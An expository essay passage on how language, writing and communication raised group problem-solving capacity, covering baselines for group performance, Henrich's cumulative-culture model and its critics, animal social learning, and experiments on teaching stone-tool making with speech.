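# How language, writing and instant communication raised the problem-solving capacity of human groups, and what that implies for judging AI

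## What it means for a group to outperform its members

Collective intelligence is a group's capacity to solve problems. Researchers measure it by scoring what the group produces together and comparing that score with what people can do alone. The groups range from two people judging a faint image to all the world's scientists. People first shared what they knew through speech, then through writing and print, and later by post, telegraph and internet. On the usual account, each new means of communication let groups solve problems that earlier groups could not. Whether that is right depends on what "could not" means and on whom the group is compared with. The same choice of comparison arises in judging AI, since some definitions of superintelligence compare AI with one person and others with a large organisation.

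Scholars disagree about what "collective intelligence" means. Baltzersen, in *Cultural-Historical Perspectives on Collective Intelligence*, describes a literature that covers everything from small teams to the whole of human civilisation, though some contributors want to exclude small teams. Anita Woolley and her colleagues use a narrower definition, which *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) quotes: "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks". This definition treats collective intelligence as a trait, the group's counterpart to general intelligence in a person, and some researchers doubt that the trait exists. The plain sense of the term does not require such a trait, because a group that is very good at building bridges and hopeless at everything else can still solve problems that its members may be unable to solve alone.

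### Speed, breadth and reach

Ten people looking for one misplaced book in a library can divide the shelves among them and find it in roughly a tenth of the time one person would need. This gain is in speed. If they have ten different books to find and each person looks for one, the gain is in breadth, meaning the group works on more problems at once. Neither gain requires anyone to know something the others don't, and any one of them could have done the whole job with more time.

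Ten specialists can together build a ship that none of them could build alone. One shapes the hull, another forges the fittings and another cuts the sails. None can do the others' work, and most could not even tell whether it had been done well. The group has greater reach than its members, where reach is the set of problems that a person or group can solve at all. Greater reach usually comes from a division of cognitive labour, in which different people know different parts of the solution. Some of it comes only from muscle, as when ten people lift a timber that one cannot, without passing on any knowledge. Reach is the gain that matters most for the history of communication because, according to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, the modern world is too complicated for even the smartest person to recreate.

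Results that combine speed and quality are easy to misread. Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and two co-authors ran an experiment in which participants assigned students to rooms. Each student got a different benefit from each room, and the rules kept certain students apart. The experimenters made the puzzle more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, groups on the most complex versions were as fast as their fastest members, but the quality of their solutions fell. The time saved outweighed the loss of quality, so the groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals. That is a real advantage, but it does not mean that the groups found better answers.

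### Compared with whom?

Suppose a puzzle has one right answer, which everyone recognises once someone says it. A person working alone finds it 30% of the time, and a group of four talking it over finds it 60% of the time. Is the group smarter than its members?

The group solves the problem 60% of the time, compared with 30% for its average member. If the same four people worked in separate rooms, the chance that all four would fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. Conversation has therefore lowered the group's success rate by 16 percentage points. Psychologists call this shortfall process loss, the gap between what the members could achieve together and what they do achieve.

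The four people in separate rooms are a nominal group, which has the same number of people as a real group, but they work alone and their results are combined afterwards. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes the first use of nominal groups to study brainstorming, by Taylor, Berry and Block in 1958. People thought up ideas for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters then pooled the ideas of four solitary workers, counting duplicate ideas only once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe tabulated, 18 favoured the nominal group, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. This is a strong result about the number of ideas, but the findings on average quality and the number of good ideas were inconsistent.

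A different baseline is the best member. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, distinguish weak synergy, where the group beats the average of its members, from strong synergy, where it beats the best of them. Both are simple subtractions:

- weak synergy = group score − mean of the members' scores
- strong synergy = group score − highest member's score

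In the first study, 146 students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in the Canadian winter and ranked 12 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. Each ranking was scored by how close it came to an expert ranking. On average, groups did about as well as their average member (a weak synergy of −0.21 points) and clearly worse than their best member (a strong synergy of −5.50 points).

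The best-member baseline is stricter than it seems, because the experimenter picks the best member after seeing the scores. That member's score reflects luck as well as ability, and in a larger group someone is more likely to get lucky. The group has to decide whom to trust before the scores are known.

*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of baseline matters. The study randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes on tasks drawn from a set of 20, and compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen solo worker in 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of the solo workers they were compared with in only 5. Someone could therefore use accurate figures from this one dataset to claim either that groups are smarter than individuals or that they aren't.

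One of their tasks, thinking up ways to sort foods into categories, shows how a group can beat its best member but may still produce fewer ideas than its members would have alone. Groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best solo worker. Hu and colleagues point out that if every member of a group worked at that best level, the ratio would be three for a group of three and six for a group of six. A real nominal group, in which people work alone and then pool their ideas, would fall below that ceiling because its members repeat one another and are not all as productive as the best. Pooled solo work would probably still have beaten the groups, though the figure of 1.6 doesn't prove it.

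The last comparison is with one person who has unlimited time. If that person would eventually solve the problem, the group was only faster. Experimenters can approximate this comparison by letting one person try again. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* notes that the average of several estimates by the same person can beat any single estimate by that person, because the errors partly cancel. Some of a pair's advantage over an individual may therefore come from making two attempts rather than from talking. However, in the puzzle above, one person with four attempts would match the four people in separate rooms only if each attempt were independent of the others, and people tend to repeat their own mistakes.

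"Unlimited" also needs a definition. Given a thousand years and a perfect memory, one person might learn all ten trades and build the ship, in which case the specialists would only have saved time. Real people get one lifetime and forget things. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) uses a standard closer to these human limits when it describes cumulative culture as behaviour that no single individual could invent alone. What the lone person starts with also matters, because a scholar with a thousand years and a library is drawing on the work of everyone who wrote the books.

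In a 1982 review of the experimental literature, Hill distinguished between comparing a group with an individual, with its most competent individual, with the pooled responses of individuals, and with mathematical models of how a group ought to perform. People still overlook these distinctions when they say that two heads are better than one.

### What a new medium can change

A new medium can change how many people are connected, how accurately they copy knowledge from one another, how much of it they keep, and how fast it travels, even though their brains stay the same.

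Storage, transmission fidelity, speed and outreach can change separately. A clay tablet preserves a record after its writer has died, but it travels no faster than the person carrying it. The telegraph made messages far faster but did little for storage. The internet changed all four. Baltzersen lists instant storage, transmission without loss, the end of delay, and an outreach that is in principle global, though people without access are not connected. "Without loss" also needs qualifying, because fidelity here means how much of a skill or idea survives being passed from one person to the next. A computer can copy a surgical manual perfectly, and the reader may still be unable to perform the surgery.

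Researchers in cultural evolution use a similar list. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes innovation to sociality, transmission fidelity and the diversity of cultural traits. The first two correspond roughly to connection and faithful copying. Diversity is a property of the people, not of the channel, and a medium that connects everybody could reduce it by leading them all to copy the same thing.

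### When the changes happened

The dates grow firmer towards the present.

| Change | Approximate date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Capacity present by about 135,000 years ago, perhaps much earlier | More faithful copying of skills and ideas |
| Writing | About 3300 BC in Mesopotamia | Knowledge outlasts memory |
| Printing | Woodblocks in China by the 9th century; Gutenberg's press about 1450 | Many identical copies, many more readers |
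| Post | Relays for rulers in antiquity; public services in Europe from the 16th and 17th centuries | Regular contact between distant people |
| Telegraph | Electric lines in commercial use from about 1840 | Messages outrun any messenger |
| Internet | Forerunner network in 1969; World Wide Web open to the public in 1991 | All four quantities at once |

The evidence for language is only indirect. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, infer from genetic studies that the capacity existed about 135,000 years ago at the latest, give or take 20,000 years. That date doesn't show when people began to talk. Colagè and d'Errico, working from archaeological finds, think that some form of overt explanation, perhaps mixing gesture and speech, goes back at least 600,000 years. They place the tipping point for modern language between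 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

Writing is hard to date partly because it is hard to define. The earliest known texts come from the city of Uruk, in present-day Iraq, and Discover's *What the Earliest Texts Say About the Invention of Writing* dates them to between 3350 and 3100 BC. But writing developed gradually, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, warns that the line between rudimentary proto-writing and true writing is hard to draw. Research described by Saarland University (2026) blurs the line further by finding that hunter-gatherers some 40,000 years earlier marked figurines and tools with sequences of signs whose information density is statistically comparable to that of the first Uruk tablets. Those older signs repeat in a way that spoken language does not, so they are probably not writing in the full sense. But the early tablets are repetitive in the same way, so it would be inconsistent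 to exclude the figurines for that reason and still count the tablets.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The difference between what people could do before and after each date on the timeline cannot simply be credited to the medium, because other things that affect problem-solving also changed in the same period (confounding).

Uruk, for example, grew from about 20,000 to 50,000 residents in the centuries around the first texts, according to Discover. If every resident had kept solving problems at the old rate, the city would have solved two and a half times as many, with or without writing. Growth also put more people within talking distance of each other, so one of the four quantities rose without a new medium. Growth may also have led to writing, rather than the reverse. Scholars think that officials devised writing to keep track of goods and services because the city had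 become too big to run from memory.

Later transitions have the same problem, with more factors to separate. Population, schooling and wealth all rose in the centuries after Gutenberg, and each helps people solve problems. Statistical adjustment is of limited help because some of these changes are partly effects of the medium. If print made schoolbooks cheap and cheap schoolbooks increased enrollment, then adjusting for schooling also removes part of the effect of print. Without that adjustment, the analysis attributes to print the effects of schools that would have opened anyway.

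The record is also uneven, because societies without writing leave bones and stones but no accounts of what they knew. Colagè and d'Errico cite work on present-day African foragers, who may leave few lasting traces of symbolic life even though their behaviour is fully modern. Part of any apparent jump may therefore reflect a change in how much evidence survived. But Colagè and d'Errico also cite a test of the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, whose conclusion was that preservation alone does not explain the increase.

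Hu and colleagues could avoid most of this by randomly assigning people to work alone or in a group, but historians can't randomly assign writing to cities. Discover's *How Humans Invented Writing* lists at least four independent inventions, in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, which is still very few cases. Printing and the telegraph provide more comparisons because they reached some towns years before others. Where the delay was unrelated to how well a town was already doing, historians can use the towns that got the technology later as a comparison group.

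## How knowledge accumulates across generations

Long before writing, people used skills built up through cumulative culture to make things that none of them could have invented alone. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, needed fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials to make a bone-tipped arrow. *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), cites making the arrow as a skill that is hard to work out by oneself, because small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affect how the arrow performs.

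No step in the process requires much cleverness. A beginner who copies an arrow maker usually makes a worse arrow, because watching someone work doesn't reveal how hard they are pressing or why they chose that branch. But a few copies turn out better than the original, through luck or experiment. The next beginners look for whoever makes the best arrows and copy that person, so the improvement spreads, most of the mistakes disappear with the people who made them, and the following generation starts from the better arrow.

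The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, who introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993, compare the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forwards. But groups can also lose knowledge when they become too small or too isolated, or when learners lose contact with the people who know, according to Derex (2026) in *Cumulative Culture*. Derex adds that people can refine a technique without understanding why it works, as long as they copy whoever gets the best results. Researchers still disagree about how much causal reasoning contributes to such improvements.

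### What stranded explorers lacked

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two British ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate fish and a flour made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo but still wasted away, probably because they skipped the steps the Yandruwandha used to neutralise an enzyme in it that destroys vitamin B1. John King, the party's only survivor, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

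Henrich tells both stories in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that the explorers had the same brains as the local people and every reason to use them, so they must have failed because they lacked inherited know-how. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) draws the same conclusion from such failures.

Franklin's expedition is the weaker example because many of its men were ill, and it landed far more of them in one place than Inuit hunters would have tried to feed there. Burke and Wills had food and lacked only the method of preparing it. People also remember both expeditions because they ended badly, but they do show that a person's ability to solve a problem alone depends heavily on whose knowledge that person grew up with.

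### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich modeled the copying process mathematically. In a group of N people who can all learn from one another, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, here called the expert. The most likely result is a skill that falls short of the expert's by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, so a few learners surpass the expert.

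The average skill of the group then changes for two reasons:

- **Learners gain by choosing the expert.** The chance that one person's skill is no higher than x is exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)), where m is the most likely skill. The chance that all N people are at or below x is that expression to the power N, which works out as the same curve moved up by β ln N. The best of N people is therefore, on average, β ln N above the group's mean.
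- **Learners lose by copying imperfectly.** The most likely copy is α below the expert. The long tail pulls the average copy up again by βε, where ε ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so the average loss is α − βε.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's result:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical population of

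N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α is seven times β, N* is exp(6.423), or about 616. With more learners than that, the skill improves from one generation to the next. With fewer, it decays, even though everyone copies the best person. Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β and need many more learners. A ratio of 8 requires about 1,670 and a ratio of 9 about 4,550.

Because N enters only through its logarithm, adding people brings diminishing returns. Every doubling adds the same 0.69β to the change per generation, so a population that grows from 100 to 200 learners gains as much as one that grows from one million to two million. Better copying can help much more. If good teaching, for instance by speech, halved α and left β alone, an α/β ratio of 7 would fall to 3.5 and the critical population would fall from 616 to about 19. But if the teaching also made everyone's attempts more alike, β would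 fall too. Halving both would leave the critical population unchanged, because the group would make fewer bad copies but also fewer lucky ones.

All these numbers are illustrations. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, and hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. The choice of a Gumbel curve matters less, since Muthukrishna and Henrich report that later mathematical work by Kobayashi and Aoki reached the same general conclusion without it. The logarithm does depend on the shape of the curve's tail, and with an ordinary bell curve the benefit of extra people would grow even more slowly.

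### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge to Australia and isolated the Tasmanians. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

Henrich interprets the archaeology as evidence that the Tasmanians had once known more. At Rocky Cape, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Their stone tools, however, became somewhat finer over the same period.

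The formula can produce that mixture of loss and improvement. Suppose isolation cuts the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, the figures Henrich uses as an illustration. A skill with a ratio of 8 would go from gaining about 0.9β per generation to losing about 0.5β. A skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners. He starts from a population of 4,000, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts.

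Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built bark canoes that Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy. If so, the islanders kept harder skills than the one they lost, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich, however, describes the same boats as crude canoe-rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

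Other archaeologists think that the Tasmanians had good reasons to change their habits. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, and grease may have kept people warmer than clothing did. Henrich responds with the example of Tierra del Fuego, which is ten degrees further south and has similar winds and vegetation. People there hunted seals too, but they also fished with nets and barbed spears and wore sewn capes and leggings. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that the climate made fishing and clothing pointless, but it doesn't show that the Tasmanians ever had all the tools they lacked in the eighteenth century. Some archaeologists suspect that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, though Henrich notes that seal bones continue into the later layers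 after the fish bones stop.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues to Vaesen and colleagues, leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on it. That is a fair description of the formula. But Tasmania is the best-known example of the effect, and the only loss both sides accept is of a fairly simple tool.

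The rest of the dispute is about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mostly from their parents, and their simulations show that population size makes no difference if children learn from nobody else. Henrich and colleagues reply that the 2004 paper already dealt with this. If learners copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is p times what it would be if they always copied the expert, so skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same. They add that foragers commonly learn from their parents first and then from anyone visibly better, as the Aka of central Africa do with great hunters.

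The evidence that people seek out better performers is persuasive, but the algebra is less convincing. The critical population, N*, stays the same only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying anyone else, the losses stay the same while the gains shrink with p, so N* rises. A society where people rarely learn outside the family could then need far more than 616 learners to maintain a skill with a ratio of 7.

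### Do larger populations have better tools?

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten Pacific island groups used to catch seafood around the time of early European contact in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of tool in each group and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Groups with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times the population but about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

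Ten groups is a small sample, and Hawaii was far larger than any of the others. The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, concluded that neither the data from Tasmania nor the data from Oceania support Henrich's model. Read favours the risk hypothesis, which holds that people make elaborate tools where a failed hunt or harvest would be most dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that Henrich's mechanism works only if the best individuals are implausibly skilled, and that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour the risk hypothesis.

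Whether larger populations have more complex tools seems to depend on how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small-scale food-producing societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool they had and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts, and environmental risk added nothing significant. However, *Tool use as adaptation* reports that the same research team found risk to be the better predictor among North American hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found that population size mattered.

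Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures for groups that were in close contact with their neighbours. In the model, N is the number of people who share knowledge, so a band of 50 that trades techniques with forty other bands might have an N in the thousands. The objection is legitimate, but it applies equally to positive results that rest on census figures. Kline and Boyd's study is stronger here because sea separates the islands and the researchers had information on contact between them.

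Even a solid correlation could have a different cause. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies have more specialists, who get better at a craft because they practise it all day. The group would still gain from its size, but through the division of cognitive labour rather than the chance of finding an exceptional person to copy.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can separate these causes, though on a tiny scale. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then drew them in a computer game that scored the results. The nets were harder to make and earned higher scores. Each student played 15 rounds, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. After a round, students could see the others' scores and study how one of them had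 made a tool. In larger groups, the tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and students were more likely to keep making both kinds.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of people a learner could copy. Participants had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software and then leave instructions for the next generation of participants. Over ten generations, people who could learn from five predecessors got steadily better, while people with only one predecessor did not improve. A second experiment started with trained experts in tying knots. The skill declined in both conditions, but faster and further when each learner had one teacher. This decline is the closest laboratory counterpart to what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania.

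Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from the arrowhead experiment and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 study of paper planes, also went against the theory. Each participant could learn from one, two or four predecessors, and the planes flew further over the generations only when participants had one predecessor. Participants with more predecessors had better planes to copy but did not manage to use them, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

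Derex and Mesoudi reply in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that participants in the plane experiment had to study each predecessor for 90 seconds, in random order, so they could not concentrate on the best. They count five experiments, by four research groups, that support an effect of group size. They admit that most of these let people combine ideas from several predecessors, which Henrich's model leaves out. The experiments therefore support the broad claim that people do better when they can choose whom to learn from. Because the groups had at most 16 people, the experiments cannot show whether the benefit keeps growing with the logarithm of population size in populations of thousands.

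### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich extend this reasoning from arrows and nets to all innovation. They argue that a society works as a collective brain, in which people learn from one another and combine ideas into new inventions without depending on any particular genius. The three factors they name each correspond to a term in the formula: sociality is N, transmission fidelity is high when α is low, and transmission variance, their term for the diversity of what people end up doing, is β. Connecting everyone to everyone can therefore raise N but lower β.

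Muthukrishna and Henrich's historical evidence is mostly a collection of cases, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the idea on a random sample of inventions. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus. Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, had read the same essays by Thomas Malthus. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, but he recognized the importance of the accident because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

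The cases are good evidence that any one inventor was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that individual ability doesn't matter, since Leibniz, who could have replaced Newton, was also exceptionally talented. A moderate version of the thesis fits the facts better. Talented people make the discoveries, but which ones they can make depends on the ideas already circulating around them.

### What other animals can do

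Two experiments in 2024 gave strong evidence that some animals can learn from each other what they could not have worked out alone, an ability many researchers had long thought only humans had. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports one of them. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned to open the box.

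Alice Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box they could open only by pushing one tab aside and then another. Bees without a teacher failed to open it, even with up to 24 days to try. The researchers trained a few bees by giving them an extra reward for the first step, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that reward.

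In both experiments, the animals learned something beyond what they had found by themselves, but humans had invented it and the animals did not improve it. Chimpanzees can sometimes supply the invention too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' separate discoveries combined into a new way of using a tool, which others then copied. That was a single improvement, and Derex notes that proposed cases of cumulative culture in animals typically lack a sustained increase in complexity. Some researchers now think that humans are set apart by open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more varied things. On this view, it may depend on abilities such as setting new goals, combining parts into wholes and reasoning by analogy.

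Humans also have more individuals to learn from than chimpanzees do. Derex and Mesoudi cite estimates that a hunter-gatherer interacts with about 300 adults of the same sex in a lifetime, and a male chimpanzee with about 20 other males. Even if chimpanzees copied as well as people do, under Henrich's formula 20 learners could sustain only skills with a ratio of α to β below about 3.6, compared with 6.3 for 300 learners.

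## What shared language added

When a chimpanzee learns to open a box of peanuts, the others can only watch. It can't tell them which step matters, or that the drawer sticks in wet weather. A person can explain both in a few seconds, even to someone who has never seen the box.

Researchers have measured how much talking helps when one person teaches another. Language also lets people refer to absent or imaginary things, make endless new sentences from a limited vocabulary, plan together, and inherit concepts that earlier speakers found useful. The evidence for these other effects is less direct, partly because every known human group has a language, so researchers have no group without one to compare.

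### Teaching people to make stone flakes

From about 2.5 million years ago, early relatives of modern humans made cutting tools by striking one stone with another to knock off sharp flakes, a technology archaeologists call Oldowan. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) had 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn this technique in chains. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain, who taught the second, and so on for up to five or ten people. Each learner had five minutes with a tutor and then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one piece of flint.

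The chains differed in what the tutor could do:

- With reverse engineering, learners saw only the tutor's finished flakes.
- With imitation, they watched the tutor work but could not interact.
- With basic teaching, the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view, and adjust the learner's grip.
- With gestural teaching, both could use any gesture but make no sound.
- With verbal teaching, they could also talk.

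Morgan and colleagues paid students more for making better flakes and, in the three teaching conditions, also paid them more when their pupils made better flakes. The table gives the estimates for the first student in a chain.

| Measure | Reverse engineering | Imitation | Basic teaching | Gestural teaching | Verbal teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality of flakes (score) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
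| Usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Usable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
| Share of the core used up | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a blow gave a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Watching a tutor was hardly better than looking at finished flakes. Students taught verbally scored highest on all six measures, and their total quality was nearly double that of students who had seen only the flakes. However, gestures alone produced almost two-thirds of that gain (6.8 of 10.6 points). Tutors who could talk could also gesture, so the last column measures the effect of adding speech to gesture. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) reports that learners taught with speech alone did worse than those taught with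 gestures alone. Someone learning a manual skill needs to see it, and speech helps with the parts that are hard to see.

One such part is the platform angle, the angle at the edge of the core where the blow lands. Morgan and colleagues found from the transcripts that tutors explained this angle to pupils. The researchers suggest that a label like "platform angle" breaks the task into parts, directs attention to the important one, and gives pupils a way to teach it to others.

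But performance fell along every chain that had begun with teaching, and by the fifth student the five conditions were about equal. In the verbal chains, people said less and got more of it wrong as the chain went on. Advice about where to strike lasted longer, but the platform angle was among the first ideas to disappear. This decline is less damaging to the case for speech than it looks, because every tutor after the first was a beginner who had started learning minutes earlier, whereas a real apprentice practises for years before teaching anyone.

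Students who have talked since infancy are also poor stand-ins for early toolmakers. Those who learned in silence could still talk themselves through the task in their heads, and everyone had read an information sheet and tested flakes to learn what makes a good one. A species that had never had speech might have been better or worse at learning by watching. Morgan and colleagues accept that the five conditions might have converged with more time, but suspect the differences would have grown first. They also describe two earlier experiments with more advanced tools, which compared only speech and gesture. One found no difference, but its only measure was an experimenter's yes-or-no judgement of each learner. In the other, both groups made equally good tools, but learners who had heard instructions copied the instructor's technique more accurately.

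Because each richer form of teaching tended to help, Morgan and colleagues draw the bolder evolutionary conclusion that a species that depended on stone tools would have gained from every small improvement in communication, from guiding a learner's hand to speaking in full sentences. *The origins of language in teaching* argues that early humans needed signals they could learn, because their tools and ways of finding food changed faster than the climate did, and a fixed set of inborn calls could not have kept up.

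Oldowan tools barely changed for 700,000 years. Morgan and colleagues suggest this was because the toolmakers learned mostly by watching, which was too unreliable to spread improvements. But if better communication was so useful, it is odd that it took so long to evolve. They answer that it may well have evolved during that time, and that toolmakers also lacked other abilities, such as planning long sequences of actions. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since the theory would fit both a long standstill and rapid progress.

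### Words, sentences and plans

Speech lets people discuss things they can't point to, such as a spring that dried up two generations ago or a river that might flood next month. It also lets a whole group learn from an accident that only one member survived, and reject a bad idea before anyone has tried it.

Speakers can do this with a vocabulary small enough to learn. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a person can make 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences of the form "the dog chased the boy". Most would be silly, but a listener could understand nearly all of them the first time they heard them. A species with a separate call for each message would have to learn 100 million calls.

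A limit on memory may explain why languages have this structure. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) measured how much the earlier part of a message reveals about the later part, which is roughly how much a listener must keep in mind to predict what comes next. In simulations, the codes that kept this quantity lowest split each message into nearly independent pieces, much like words and phrases. Futrell and Hahn also found low values in texts from many real languages.

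Combining words also lets people agree on a plan. Suppose five hunters want to block as many of a valley's eight exits as they can. If each picks an exit at random, the chance that they all choose different ones is (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / 8⁵, or about 21%. If they can talk first, it is close to 100%. Hunters who know each other well would do better than chance without talking, because they would remember their usual places. Speech helps most when the valley is unfamiliar or the plan has to change.

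Children who learn a language inherit distinctions that they didn't have to invent. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) gives kinship terms as an example. Some languages have many precise terms and others have a few broad ones, but nearly all balance simplicity and precision so efficiently that a simpler system would tell the listener less. A community's vocabulary is also richest on the subjects where it has most to say. Words are therefore part of cumulative culture, because many people helped find out which distinctions were worth making.

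### How much a speaker can get across

Speech carries information slowly. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A syllable that could have been any of 32 equally likely ones gives the listener five bits, and one that could have been any of 256 gives eight. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports a range of five to eight bits per syllable across 17 languages.

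The figures come from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts, translated into 17 languages of Europe and Asia, and calculated

information rate = syllables per second × bits per syllable

They estimated the bits per syllable from large collections of written text, as

−Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

Here x is the previous syllable in the word, y is the next one, p(x, y) is how often the pair occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability of y after x. The more predictable the next syllable, the less information it carries.

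People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, which partly evens out how much information they convey per second. Speakers averaged 39 bits and 6.6 syllables per second. The standard deviation was 13% of the average for bits per second and 17% for syllables per second.

The true rate is lower than 39 bits per second, because listeners use much more than the previous syllable to guess what comes next. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) instead uses a classic estimate that English text carries about one bit per letter for a reader who knows what came before. At 160 words a minute, a recommended pace for narrating instructional material, and five letters a word, speech carries about 13 bits per second. The two estimates differ mostly because they take different amounts of context into account.

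Zheng and Meister argue that everything people do deliberately runs at about this speed, roughly 10 bits per second. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits per second by the same method. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 12 bits per second. Champions memorise a shuffled pack of cards in about 13 seconds, or 18 bits per second. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits per second.

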